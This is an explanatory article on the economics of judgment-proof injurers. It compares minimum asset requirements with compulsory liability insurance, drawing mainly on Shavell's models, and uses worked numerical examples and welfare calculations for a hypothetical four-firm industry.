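# Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance for Injurers Who Cannot Pay

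## How limited assets weaken liability

A party who harms others usually owes them compensation. Economists who study law treat that debt as a way of reducing harm, since someone who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. This incentive is limited because nobody can pay more than they have. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when a court's award exceeds what the party can pay. Some writers reserve the term for people who own nothing, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, and Logue (1994), in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, apply it to anyone who cannot pay the damages in full. By this definition, large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions.

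Governments have two main remedies that apply before any accident happens. An asset requirement lets people or firms take part in an activity only if their assets reach a set amount; for firms, it is usually called a minimum capital requirement. An insurance requirement lets them take part if their liability cover, plus the assets they have left after paying the premium, reaches a set amount z. A surety bond is similar to insurance: a third party promises to pay up to a set sum if the injurer does not, and usually keeps a right to recover the money from the injurer. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two remedies and notes that drivers, carriers of hazardous waste, builders and banks all face financial requirements of this general kind.

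Logue distinguished two complaints about judgment-proof injurers, that they have too little reason to avoid accidents and that their victims go uncompensated. The comparison of remedies depends mostly on the first. Shavell conceded that governments may impose asset and insurance requirements mainly to get victims paid, but he thought lawsuits were an unusually costly way to do that. He cited a 2002 survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out, with lawyers taking much of the rest. He suggested that any good justification for the requirements probably lies in their effect on behaviour.

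Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, credit the first formal analyses of that question to John Summers in 1983, Landes and Posner in 1984 and Shavell in 1986. Summers, in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, assumed that injurers care only about average outcomes and that nobody sells liability insurance. Shavell added insurance and injurers who dislike risk. He also separated the decision about whether to engage in the activity at all (the entry decision) from the decision about how much care to take.

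### The model

A person or firm with assets y is considering an activity that would bring it a gain g but might do harm h to strangers. The probability of harm is p(x), where x is the amount this potential injurer spends on care. Spending more lowers the probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The injurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000 the same as a certain loss of $10.

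What the activity costs society is the care plus the expected harm, that is, the harm multiplied by its probability:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. It satisfies the first-order condition

1 = −p′(x)h

where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as care rises, a negative number. In words, the injurer should keep adding care until the last dollar of it saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. And it should take up the activity only if the gain covers everything that remains, so only if g is at least x* + p(x*)h.

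Under strict liability, the injurer owes damages for any harm it causes, however careful it was. (Under the negligence rule, it owes damages only if its care fell below a legal standard, which gives somewhat different incentives.) If its assets are at least h, it pays for its care and expects to pay p(x)h in damages, so its expected costs equal society's. It therefore chooses x*, and enters only when entering is worthwhile. This works without any official knowing the injurer's gain or watching its precautions, which is a large part of what makes liability attractive. In Shavell's model, the state can observe the injurer's assets but not its gain or its care. If the state could observe care, it could simply order the right amount.

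With assets below h the injurer hands over everything it owns after an accident and the victims bear the rest. Its private cost becomes

x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) stands for the smaller of the two amounts. When y is the smaller, the injurer chooses its care by a different first-order condition:

1 = −p′(x)y

An injurer whose assets y are less than the harm h stops adding care when the last dollar spent reduces its expected payment by one dollar. That dollar also reduces expected harm by h/y dollars. If the injurer's assets are a quarter of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent four dollars of expected harm.

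Under Shavell's first proposition, an injurer with assets below h takes too little care and may enter when it should stay out. The lower its assets, the less care it takes and the higher the social cost of its activity. The injurer's benefit from care is proportional to its assets, y, so when y is lower, the injurer stops gaining from additional care at a lower x. Because care is already below x*, where every dollar withdrawn adds more than a dollar to expected harm, x + p(x)h rises as x falls.

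### An illustration in numbers

In a hypothetical example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, a firm that spends x on care has probability p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x) of causing harm h = 1,000. A firm that spends nothing on care has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and a firm that spends 9 has a 1% chance. A firm that must pay in full minimises x + 100/(1 + x). A firm with assets of 250 can lose only a quarter of the harm, so it minimises x + 25/(1 + x).

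| Assets y | Care x | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Social cost | Private cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 9 | 1% | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 250 | 4 | 2% | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| 90 | 2 | 3.3% | 33.3 | 35.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In this example, a firm with assets of 10 or less takes no care (last row), because the first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. Shavell found the same pattern in 1986, with injurers taking no care when their assets are low enough and more care as assets rise above that level. His later model assumes that the first small amount of care is extremely effective, so anyone with assets to lose takes at least a little.

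The two errors in the table also grow at different rates as assets fall. When assets drop from 1,000 to 250, social cost rises by only 5, since care near its best level can fall some way before the loss becomes serious. Private cost, which determines whether a firm enters, drops from 19 to 9. A fully solvent firm enters if it expects to gain 19 or more. The firm with 250 enters at any gain above 9, although its activity costs society 24, so society loses whenever the gain is between 9 and 24. For the firm with 90, that range is 5 to 35.3. At moderate levels of assets, then, most of the trouble in this example comes from firms that should not be in the business, and carelessness becomes the larger problem only at lower asset levels. How much lower depends on the shape of p(x), which was chosen here for its round numbers.

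The two errors also make each other worse. A firm with assets of 250 and a gain of 21 would be worth having if it took the best care, because its gain would exceed the social cost of 19. At the level of care it will actually take, it produces a net loss of 3. A firm with assets of 90 and a gain of 60 should take part in the activity even at its low level of care, but its balance sheet doesn't distinguish it from a firm with the same assets and a gain of 10.

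The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that care is a non-monetary cost, such as effort or attention, so taking care does not use up assets that victims could otherwise collect. If care costs money, the firm with 250 has only 250 − x left to lose after spending x on care. It would have lost that money anyway in an accident, so each dollar of care effectively costs it less than a dollar. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, following work by Beard from 1990, describe this as a subsidy to precaution, and it can even lead some injurers to take more care than is best. Shavell pointed out that the effect shrinks as the probability of harm falls. In the example it is negligible, raising the firm's care only from 4 to about 4.01.

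The other simplification is that victims cannot collect the injurer's gain either. That fits a driver whose gain is the pleasure of an outing better than it fits a company. If the gain is money and is still there when the accident happens, the injurer has y + g at stake and so takes more care. A firm with assets of 90 and 160 of profit in hand would behave like the firm with assets of 250. The same problem remains as long as assets and gain together are less than the harm.

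Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that, in this basic model, an injurer who can pay only a fraction of the harm takes the same care as a solvent one who pays in full but faces liability only that fraction of the time. The firm with 250 is thus as careful as a rich firm that escapes three lawsuits in four. Their paper also shows that the equivalence fails when care costs money or reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. Earlier writers could therefore treat insolvent and untraceable injurers as a single problem only because they kept to the simplest case.

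### Why a judgment-proof injurer does not insure

A firm with assets of 250 could pay its victims in full if it bought liability cover for 1,000, and the premium would make it bear the cost of the risk. In the model, however, the firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, even at a fair premium. A fair premium equals the probability of harm times the cover bought, with nothing added for the insurer's expenses or profit.

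Injurers with limited assets have little reason to buy full liability insurance, because most of the cover would pay for harm they could not have paid for themselves. In Shavell's example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 might cause harm of $100,000. If he bought full cover, 70% of his premium would go toward the $70,000 he could never have paid. Smaller amounts of cover do not help him either. In Shavell's later example, a person with $10,000 faces a 10% chance of causing harm of $50,000. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000. If he buys $1,000 of cover for a premium of $100, his expected loss rises to $1,090, because after an accident the insurer's $1,000 goes to the victim and he still loses his remaining $9,900.

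In general, buying insurance leaves an injurer worse off if his assets, y, are less than the harm, h. If the cover is too small to leave him with anything after an accident, he gains nothing from the premium. If it is large enough to leave him something, his premium and damages together average p·h, the whole expected harm, whereas without insurance he would pay only p·y on average. An injurer with assets above h is indifferent between insuring and not insuring if he is risk-neutral and the premium is fair.

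If the probability of harm stays at 2%, full cover would cost the firm with 250 in the running example a premium of 20, while it expects to pay 5 without insurance. The firm would still be better off uninsured even if the insurer could see its care and lowered the premium as care improved. With such a policy, it would raise its spending on care to 9 and pay a premium of 10, for a total of 19, compared with 9 if it stayed uninsured.

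Risk aversion changes this only partly. A risk-averse injurer will pay something for certainty, but much of the premium buys protection for other people, and this matters more the fewer assets he has. Shavell, who traces the basic point to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), shows that for a fixed probability of harm, a risk-averse injurer buys no cover if his assets are below a critical level and full cover if they are above it. The critical level can be high. Suppose the value a person places on his wealth is proportional to its square root, a standard textbook way of representing risk aversion, and he has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. He then goes without insurance until his assets reach about 500, half of the harm.

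When care can change the probability of an accident and insurers can observe and price that care, injurers with assets above the critical level still insure in full and take the best care. If insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and injurers who do insure buy only partial cover, because full cover would leave them no reason to be careful and so would raise the premium.

Injurers with the fewest assets are therefore the least likely to buy liability insurance. Their choice is rational, so better information would not change it, and those who are risk-neutral would decline coverage even at an actuarially fair price. Such injurers will carry insurance only if required to.

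## Minimum asset requirements

A minimum asset requirement allows only parties with at least a set level of assets to take part in an activity, and it does not require an insurer. When Shavell published his analysis in 2005, he knew of no earlier study of such requirements as a general remedy for judgment-proof injurers. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, knew of no formal study since. The theory therefore consists mostly of one model and a few variations on it.

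In the model, the government can see an injurer's assets but not its care, though it can work out the care from the assets. For example, a firm with 90 to lose will spend 2 on care. The government cannot work out the injurer's gain from the activity from its assets, because Shavell assumes, for simplicity, that gains and assets are independent. Poor injurers therefore have on average as much to gain as rich ones.

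### Four firms

Suppose that four firms want to enter the industry in the running example, where the potential harm is 1,000 (amounts are in millions of dollars). Two have assets of 90 and two have 250. In each pair, one firm would gain 20 from the activity and the other would gain 50. Without a minimum asset requirement, all four enter, because the private cost is only 5 for each poorer firm and 9 for each richer one. A firm's contribution to social welfare is its gain minus the social cost of its activity if it enters, and zero if it stays out.

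| Assets | Gain | Social cost | Contribution with no rule | Contribution with a floor of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 35.3 | −15.3 | 0 |
| 90 | 50 | 35.3 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 250 | 20 | 24 | −4 | −4 |
| 250 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | | | 21.3 | 22 |

The minimum asset requirement produces a net gain of only 0.7. It prevents a loss of 15.3 but also eliminates a benefit of 14.7.

That 14.7 comes from the firm with assets of 90 and a gain of 50, the kind of efficient small firm people have in mind when they object to capital requirements. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, an earlier version of the analysis, described the same cost as the exclusion of "relatively efficient firms with low assets". The objection is right about this firm, but a regulator can't exempt it without also exempting the firm that would gain 20, since both would claim to gain 50. If the regulator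 could see gains, it would turn away the two firms that gain 20 and admit the other two, for a total of 40.7.

"Efficient" has a narrow meaning here, though. The small firm gains 45 on average, while strangers bear 30.3 in uncompensated expected losses. The contribution of 14.7 is the difference between the two. Shavell's measure of welfare adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so the firm's profit outweighs its victims' losses. Someone who thinks strangers should not have to subsidise a business would object much less to excluding the firm, and would probably see more merit in the floor than this calculation shows.

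### The welfare function

Shavell's model has a whole population of injurers in place of the four firms. The function f(g) describes how gains vary across that population, and w(y) describes how assets vary. An injurer with assets y chooses the care x(y) that minimises its own costs. Two abbreviations make the rest easier to read:

K(y) = x(y) + p(x(y))min(y, h), the injurer's private cost

T(y) = x(y) + p(x(y))h, the cost to society

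Injurers enter if their gain is at least K(y), and each one that enters contributes g − T(y). If ŷ is the floor, social welfare is

S(ŷ) = ∫(y from ŷ to ∞) { ∫(g from K(y) to ∞) (g − T(y)) f(g) dg } w(y) dy

The inner integral adds up the contributions of everyone with a given level of assets who chooses to enter. The outer integral adds up those sums over all asset levels at or above the floor. The floor appears only as the lower limit of the outer integral.

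Raising the floor slightly therefore removes the people whose assets are exactly at the floor and changes nothing else. The effect on welfare is the derivative

S′(ŷ) = w(ŷ) × { ∫(g from K to T) (T − g) f(g) dg − ∫(g from T to ∞) (g − T) f(g) dg }

with K and T both taken at ŷ. The integral from K to T covers people who would enter although their gain is less than the cost they impose, and society saves T − g by keeping each of them out. The integral from T upwards covers people whose gain exceeds that cost, and society loses g − T with each of them. The floor should keep rising for as long as the saving is larger than the loss. With the four firms, a floor that rises past 90 saves 15.3 and loses 14.7, which is just worth doing. If it rose past 250 it would save 4 and lose 26.

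Comparing the two integrals amounts to comparing averages. At any level of assets, the floor should exclude the group if the average gain of those who would enter is less than the social cost of their taking part. Kim and Koh state the condition this way for a variant of the model in which care reduces the size of the harm. At the best floor, the people who only just qualify gain, on average, as much as the expected harm they cause, so their taking part doesn't change welfare. In the example, firms with assets of 90 have an average gain of 35 and a social cost of 35.3, so the floor should exclude them. If the larger gain were 51, the average would be 35.5, and the floor would reduce welfare.

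### When a floor is worth having, and how high it should be

Shavell's second proposition has two parts. The first is that a positive floor is worthwhile if, and only if, the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care:

E(g) < p(0)h

A minimum asset requirement first excludes people with no assets. They have nothing to lose, so they take no care, and they enter however little they stand to gain. Because they all enter, their average gain is E(g), the average for the whole population. Each causes expected harm of p(0)h. If E(g) is less than p(0)h, excluding them makes society better off, and even a very low requirement is better than none.

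That proves the "if". The "only if" also requires that whenever the people with nothing are worth admitting, every richer group is too. This holds in the model. Below h, people with more assets take more care, so the social cost of their activity is lower. They also have more to lose by entering, which discourages those who would gain little, so the average gain among those who do enter is higher. Therefore, if the people with nothing are worth admitting, any floor lowers welfare.

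The same reasoning shows that there is only one best floor. As the floor rises, the group at the margin improves, which weakens the case for raising it further. Welfare therefore rises until the floor reaches its best level, then falls.

The condition compares E(g), the average gain across everyone who might take up the activity, including people with hardly anything to gain, with p(0)h, the expected harm when nobody takes any care. It doesn't test whether each poor injurer does more harm than good. If the average gain is high enough, the best floor is zero even if many entrants with no assets do net damage, because a floor that excluded them would also exclude equally poor entrants whose gains exceed the expected harm. In the four-firm example, E(g) is 35 and p(0)h is 100, so a floor would be justified if some would-be entrants had almost no assets.

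The second part of the proposition is that the best floor is always below h. This may be surprising, since h looks like the natural amount to require: everyone who met such a floor could pay in full, would take the best care and would enter only when they should. But suppose the floor is 1,000 in the running example and the government lowers it to 990. The firms that now qualify have almost everything at stake. A firm with 990 has a private cost of 18.9, against a social cost of 19.0, so the only firms that enter when they shouldn't are those that would gain between 18.9 and 19.0, and each does damage of at most 0.1. Meanwhile, a firm with 990 that would gain 50 can now take part, and it adds 31. For floors sufficiently close to h, the mistakes are both rare and small, while the benefit from each firm that ought to be there is as large as ever. It therefore always pays to let in some injurers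 who can't quite pay in full. (The result depends on care changing gradually as assets change; in Kim and Koh's variant it does not, and the best floor can exceed the harm.)

### Fewer injurers, not more careful ones

A minimum asset requirement doesn't make injurers with fixed assets more careful, because their care depends on their own assets and the requirement doesn't change those. Owners who added capital to meet the requirement would change them. The firms with assets of 250 spend 4 on care both before and after the requirement, and the firm that would gain 20 still enters although it shouldn't.

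This is easy to miss in the averages. In the example, the floor increases average spending on care from 3 to 4 per firm and reduces the average chance of an accident from 2.7% to 2%. Total expected harm falls from 106.7 to 40. An official who compared the industry's accident records before and after might well conclude that the rule had made firms more careful, when in fact it had excluded the less careful half. If an asset requirement restores care at all, it does so only by excluding those who take the least. If all four firms spent the ideal 9 on care, even the ones that gain 20 would be worth having, and together the four would contribute 64, compared with 22 under the floor.

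Shavell's earlier version is a little misleading on this point. Its introduction lists inadequate care among the problems that a minimum asset requirement alleviates, and it says that firms that keep producing under one take greater care. The requirement raises the average level of care without making any particular firm more careful. The 2005 article, which has the same welfare function and proof, states that an asset requirement does not affect the incentives of those who take part.

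The earlier version includes a full analysis, omitted from the article, of firms that sell a product in a competitive market and whose accidents injure strangers. Firms differ in their production costs, and each makes one unit if the price covers its costs. Without a floor, the price leaves out the share of expected harm that judgment-proof firms will never pay, so it is too low and consumers buy too much. A floor removes some suppliers and raises the price, which partly corrects the problem.

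But the higher price also attracts other firms, with assets above the floor, that had previously found production too expensive. Some of these can't pay in full either, so they add to the unpaid harm. To be sure that a floor is worthwhile, Shavell therefore requires the average social cost of production by firms with no assets to exceed the product's value by enough to cover the damage done by the newcomers. The best floor is again below h.

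### What the regulator has to know

Officials need to know more to set a floor than to apply liability. They need to know the distribution of gains across everyone who might take part (though not any individual's gain), the size of the harm, and the whole function p(x). They need all this to predict how much care people with different assets will take and how much danger will remain. Shavell assumes that the state also knows how assets are distributed, but it could choose the best floor without knowing this, because w(ŷ) multiplies both terms of the derivative and so never changes which is larger.

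The answer is quite sensitive to these inputs. Suppose that gains in the running example are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best floor is then:

| Largest gain | Average gain | Best floor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 416 |
| 60 | 30 | 107 |
| 100 | 50 | 39 |
| 150 | 75 | 18 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

A regulator who believes that gains go up to 60 when they go up to 100 will set the floor at 107 instead of 39. This keeps out firms with assets of 90, although those that would have entered would gain 52.5 on average and cost society 35.3. Mistakes about the harm matter even more. With gains of up to 100, the best floor is 39 if the harm is 1,000 and 157 if it is 2,000, so doubling the estimate of harm quadruples the floor. For the four firms, the case for a floor of 250 was already close, and that floor would be a mistake if the harm were 980 instead of 1,000.

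Welfare rises steadily up to the best floor, so a positive floor that is too low is still better than none. It admits some groups that do more harm than good, and the resulting loss may be large if the potential harm is very large. A floor that is too high can leave society worse off than having no floor. With the four firms, a floor of 251 would empty the industry and reduce total welfare from 21.3 to 0. This seems to be a reason for an uncertain regulator to start low, at least if it is confident that E(g) is less than p(0)h. If E(g) is not less than p(0)h, every floor is too high.

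The model probably understates the harm of setting a floor too high, because Shavell assumes that those who remain behave as they did before. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that an excessive capital requirement impedes new entry and lets established firms charge monopoly prices. Established firms would then have a motive to argue for a high floor, and they are also likely to be the regulator's main source of information about gains and risks. Simkovic, in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, argues that minimum capital requirements would work better if policymakers were not so much less informed than industry.

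Easterbrook and Fischel raise two other costs that the model leaves out. One is deciding how much capital firms should have. A regulator has to decide this even for firms that never fail. Courts that make shareholders pay a bankrupt company's debts also have to judge whether its capital was adequate, but only after the company has failed.

The other cost is the capital that firms have to tie up. In Shavell's model, meeting the floor costs nothing to those who have the assets, because they only have to own them. But a company can own 250 today and lose it in some other venture before the accident happens. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that an effective requirement would make firms post a bond for their highest expected liability or keep enough money in risk-free investments to cover it. Most firms never have the worst accident, so the industry would hold far more than it would ever pay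 out. In the example, the two firms that meet the floor would together keep 500 in safe assets against expected damages of 10. Holding so much in safe assets would lower the return on their shares, and some investors would move their money to less risky industries, including money that would have gone to worthwhile firms.

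## Compulsory insurance when insurers can observe care

An insurance requirement can make each injurer more careful, which an asset requirement can't do. The version in Shavell's model follows most of the statutes he examined, such as a Florida law on hazardous waste. An injurer with assets y buys cover c for a premium π, and may take part in the activity if

y − π + c ≥ z

An injurer with assets of z or more doesn't have to buy anything. (A government could instead require a fixed amount of cover, whatever the injurer owns. Shavell expected similar conclusions about that rule, though with a lower required amount.)

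Suppose that insurers charge a fair premium and can see how much care an injurer takes, but the state can't. The premium is then p(x)c, which falls as care rises. Shavell's only reason for assuming that insurers can see care when the state can't is that insurers may be better at monitoring, and the case for the requirement depends heavily on this assumption.

### Acting as if z were at stake

An injurer with less than z buys the least cover that satisfies the rule. As long as z is no more than the harm h, an accident takes everything it has, because the victims collect both the insurer's payment and the injurer's remaining assets. Its expected wealth, net of the cost of care, is therefore

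(1 − p(x))(y − p(x)c) − x

More cover lowers this amount, for the same reason that judgment-proof injurers don't insure voluntarily, so the injurer stops where y − p(x)c + c is exactly z. (The proof is in Shavell's working paper of 2004; the published article leaves it out.)

Multiplying out the expression, and putting z in place of y − p(x)c + c, gives

y − x − p(x)z

The injurer's expected cost is thus x + p(x)z, the same as if it had assets of z and no insurance. It chooses the care x(z) that satisfies 1 = −p′(x)z, and it enters only if its gain is at least x(z) + p(x(z))z. Without the requirement, it would take the lower care x(y) and enter at any gain above x(y) + p(x(y))y. The requirement therefore raises both its care and the minimum gain at which it enters. If z = h, its care and this minimum gain are both socially optimal.

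Compulsory insurance leads injurers to take more care mostly because doing so lowers their premiums. Shavell gives an example in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. A person with $20,000 can spend $1,000 on a safety device that lowers the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. If he is uninsured, he won't buy the device because it reduces his expected payments by only $600. If he must carry full coverage, he will buy it because it cuts his premium from $10,000 to $7,000.

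An insurer could also wait until after an accident to check the injurer's care, and refuse to pay if he hadn't taken the care he promised. Shavell notes that this gives proper incentives to injurers who can pay in full, but works less well for judgment-proof ones. Suppose the person pays $7,000 for cover that depends on his having the device. If he skips the device, he has a 10% chance of losing his other $13,000, an expected loss of $1,300, so he still buys the device. Someone who started with $10,000 would have only $3,000 left to lose, and would skip it. A premium that varies with care doesn't have this weakness, because the injurer pays it whether or not there is an accident.

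The premium also affects which activities people take up. If the electricity company in Shavell's 1986 example had to insure in full, it would choose a nuclear plant over a coal plant only if the saving in production costs exceeded the increase in its premium. And if insurers can charge by the mile driven or the gallon shipped, people will drive or ship less when the last mile or gallon isn't worth its risk.

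### The four firms again

In the running example (amounts in millions of dollars), suppose the government sets z at 1,000, the full harm. Every firm now acts as if it had 1,000 at stake, so it spends 9 on care and has a 1% chance of causing the harm.

A firm with assets of 90 needs slightly more cover than the 910 it lacks, because the premium uses up some of its assets. It buys about 919 of cover for a premium of about 9.2, which leaves it with about 81. Its expected cost is 9 for care, 9.2 for the premium and 0.8 for the 1% chance of losing the remaining 81, for a total of 19. The firms with assets of 250 buy less cover but also face an expected cost of 19.

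| Assets | Gain | Cover | Premium | Contribution with no rule | With a floor of 250 | With z = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 919 | 9.2 | −15.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 50 | 919 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 0 | 31 |
| 250 | 20 | 758 | 7.6 | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| 250 | 50 | 758 | 7.6 | 26 | 26 | 31 |
| Total | | | | 21.3 | 22 | 64 |

No rule could get more than 64 from these firms. Even a regulator who could see every firm's gain and chose the entrants accordingly would reach only 40.7, because the firms it admitted would still be careless. The four insured firms cause total expected harm of 40, the same as the two firms admitted under the floor of 250.

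All four firms enter with or without the rule, so all of the improvement comes from care. The rule would affect entry if some firms gained less than 19. For example, a firm with assets of 250 and a gain of 15 enters if there is no rule, because it expects to pay only 9, and society loses 9 as a result. A floor of 250 would not keep it out either. With z at 1,000, it faces a cost of 19 and stays out.

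The regulator also needs to know much less than it does for an asset floor. To set z equal to h, it has to estimate the harm but not the distribution of gains or the function p(x), which insurers now have to estimate. Mistakes about the harm also matter less. If the regulator thought the harm was 500 and set z at 500, each firm would spend about 6.1 on care instead of 9, and the total would fall from 64 to about 59. By contrast, the case for an asset floor of 250 failed if the harm was 980 instead of 1,000.

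### The best requirement and the best floor

Shavell's third proposition is that the best requirement, z*, lies between zero and h, inclusive, and is above zero if E(g) < p(0)h. The same condition applies to an asset floor, for the same reason.

The condition was also necessary for a floor, but it isn't necessary for insurance. Suppose each of the four firms gained 200. The average gain would then be well above p(0)h, which is 100, and a floor could only do harm. An insurance requirement of 1,000 would still raise the total by 42.7, because it would make the firms more careful.

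A small insurance requirement also excludes fewer people than an equally small floor. If p(0) is 10%, a floor of 1 excludes everyone with assets below 1, while an insurance requirement of 1 excludes only those with assets below 0.1, the premium for that coverage. This difference appears in Shavell's proof as an extra factor of p(0) in the welfare effect of the first dollar of required coverage.

Setting z above h never helps. Shavell's text attributes this partly to injurers taking too much care, but in the working paper's proof they choose exactly the best care, x(h). The loss comes from the higher premium, which fewer people can afford.

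His fourth proposition is that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset floor. To prove this, he takes the best floor and finds the insurance requirement whose premium equals that floor, so that both rules exclude the same people. Suppose the best floor in the running example is 5, as it would be if gains were spread evenly from zero to 199.5. A requirement of 250 matches it, because an injurer that acts as if it had 250 at stake spends 4 on care and has a 2% chance of causing harm, so cover of 250 costs 5.

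Firms with assets below 5 are excluded under either rule, and firms with 250 or more behave the same under both because they don't need to insure. The rules affect firms in between differently. Under the asset floor, a firm with assets of 5 takes no care, expects to pay only 0.5 and costs society 100. Under the insurance requirement, it spends 4 on care, faces an expected cost of 9 and costs society 24. Firms with assets of 5 that would gain between 0.5 and 9 therefore drop out under the insurance requirement, which leaves society better off, and those that stay do much less damage. The effects are in the same direction but smaller for firms with assets closer to 250.

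Sometimes no requirement up to h has a premium as high as the best floor. In the example, full cover costs at most 10 at the best level of care, and most of the floors calculated for different ranges of gains were higher. In that case, Shavell compares the floor with full insurance (z = h). If the best floor is 107, switching to full insurance admits firms with assets between 10 and 107. They take the best care and enter only if they gain at least 19, so each one that enters adds to welfare or leaves it unchanged. Firms with assets between 107 and 1,000 now behave as if they could pay in full.

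If the best minimum asset requirement is zero, the matching insurance requirement is also zero, and the argument shows only that the best insurance requirement is no worse than the best asset requirement.

### Those who can't pay the premium

An insurance requirement still excludes some injurers for being poor. To meet a requirement of z with hardly any assets of its own, an injurer needs cover of nearly z, and in Shavell's model anyone with less than p(x(z))z can't pay for it. With K and T standing, as before, for an injurer's private cost and the cost to society, welfare is

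S(z) = ∫(y from p(x(z))z to z) { ∫(g from K(z) to ∞) (g − T(z)) f(g) dg } w(y) dy + ∫(y from z to ∞) { ∫(g from K(y) to ∞) (g − T(y)) f(g) dg } w(y) dy

The first term covers people who must insure, all of whom behave as if they had assets of z. The second covers people with assets of at least z, who behave as they would without the rule. People with assets below p(x(z))z contribute nothing to either term.

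An insurance requirement is much easier to meet than an asset floor of the same size. With z at 1,000, it excludes only firms with assets below 10. Shavell made the same point in 1986 with the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses were around $100,000. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant. A rule requiring $2 million in assets excludes some of these people, while an insurance requirement only requires them to pay the premium.

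But the people it does exclude may produce more benefit than harm. Suppose the example has a fifth firm, with assets of 8 and a gain of 150. With no rule, it takes no care and costs society 100, but it still adds 50 on balance, so the total for the five firms is 71.3. With z at 1,000, it can't pay the premium of 10, and the total is 64. Full insurance therefore does worse than no rule, and also worse than the best asset floor, which is zero here.

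The best insurance requirement still does better, as the fourth proposition implies. If the government lowers z to 640, every firm spends 7 on care, and the fifth firm can just afford the premium of 8. The original four firms together now contribute 62 instead of 64, but the fifth contributes 130.5, for a total of 192.5.

Shavell remarks that, in general, requiring insurance for the full harm may or may not be better than the best minimum asset requirement. It is worse if enough people cannot afford the premium but would gain more from the activity than the harm they cause.

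His cut-off may exaggerate the problem, however, because it assumes that an injurer chooses the level of care x(z) and then either can or can't pay the premium. When care is a matter of effort, and insurers give full credit for it, poor injurers could take more care than x(z) to lower the premium to an amount they can pay. The fifth firm could spend 11.5 on care, which would cut its chance of causing harm to 0.8% and the premium for full cover to 8. It would do so, since it has 150 to gain. The remark still holds, because taking extra care doesn't help injurers with almost nothing. A firm with assets of 0.5 would have to spend 199 on care, which is more than it could gain, and a firm with no assets can't pay any premium.

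Two earlier papers found full cover to be best because neither took account of injurers who can't afford it. Shavell showed in 1986 that if insurers can observe care, requiring injurers to buy full cover leads them to take the best level of care and to enter only when they should. Peter-J. Jost made much the same point in 1996, in *Limited Liability and the Requirement to Purchase Insurance*. Shavell assumes in a note to his 1986 paper, and again in a footnote to his 2000 paper, that injurers have enough to pay the premium.

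For many businesses that assumption is reasonable. A firm is worth having only if it gains at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than the premium for full cover, so a firm worth having can always pay if its gain is money and it can borrow against that gain. The fifth firm, which will earn 150 later, needs to borrow only 2. Shavell concludes that for firms like this, full compulsory insurance is desirable when insurers can observe care. The people who still can't pay the premium are those whose gain isn't money, such as a driver who badly needs a car, and those whose profits come later and who can't find a lender. A new firm with an untested product could easily be in the second group.

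Real premiums are also higher than fair ones. In *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, Franzoni (2026) cites evidence that insurance contracts often carry loadings of 30% to 40%, where the loading is the part of the price above expected claims. With a mark-up of 40% in the example, a firm would need assets of about 12, not 10, to buy full cover. Both firms that gain 20 would stay out, because their costs would rise to about 22. If the mark-up pays for real work by the insurer, the original four firms would contribute about 56 in total, less than 64 but still far more than the 22 they contribute under the asset floor.

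## Compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care

Compulsory insurance gets a total of 64 from the four firms only because insurers can see what each firm spends on care, which they often can't. In Shavell's 1986 paper, the distinction is roughly between equipment and behaviour. An insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but it can hardly tell how well an electricity company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. Gómez (2000), in *Cars and Accidents (II)*, draws a similar distinction. He thinks insurers can sometimes verify an anti-pollution filter in advance, because it is a fixed investment that the firm can't withdraw, but never a motorist's care.

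An insurer that can't see care has to base the premium on the care it expects. In Shavell's model the premium is still fair, meaning that π equals p(x)c, where x is the care the injurer then chooses. Insurers can work out x because they know his assets. But spending an extra dollar on care doesn't lower the injurer's premium, so he chooses x as if he had already paid it.

### Two ways in which cover weakens care

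Coverage moral hazard arises because the insurer pays what the injurer would otherwise have paid, which weakens the injurer's reason to avoid accidents. Shavell gives the example of a person with assets of $200,000 who might owe $100,000. He would pay the full amount if uninsured but only $20,000 if he had $80,000 of coverage, so the coverage leaves him with a fifth as much reason to avoid the accident.

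It doesn't arise when an accident would ruin the injurer whether or not he had a policy. Suppose the same person might owe $1,000,000 and has cover of $500,000. He loses everything in either case, and the insurer's money goes to victims who would otherwise have received nothing from him beyond his own assets. His care still falls, for a less obvious reason. If the premium is $30,000, he now has $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000. This is premium moral hazard. (Rohan Pitchford had already described a parallel effect in lending, where interest payments leave a firm with less to lose.)

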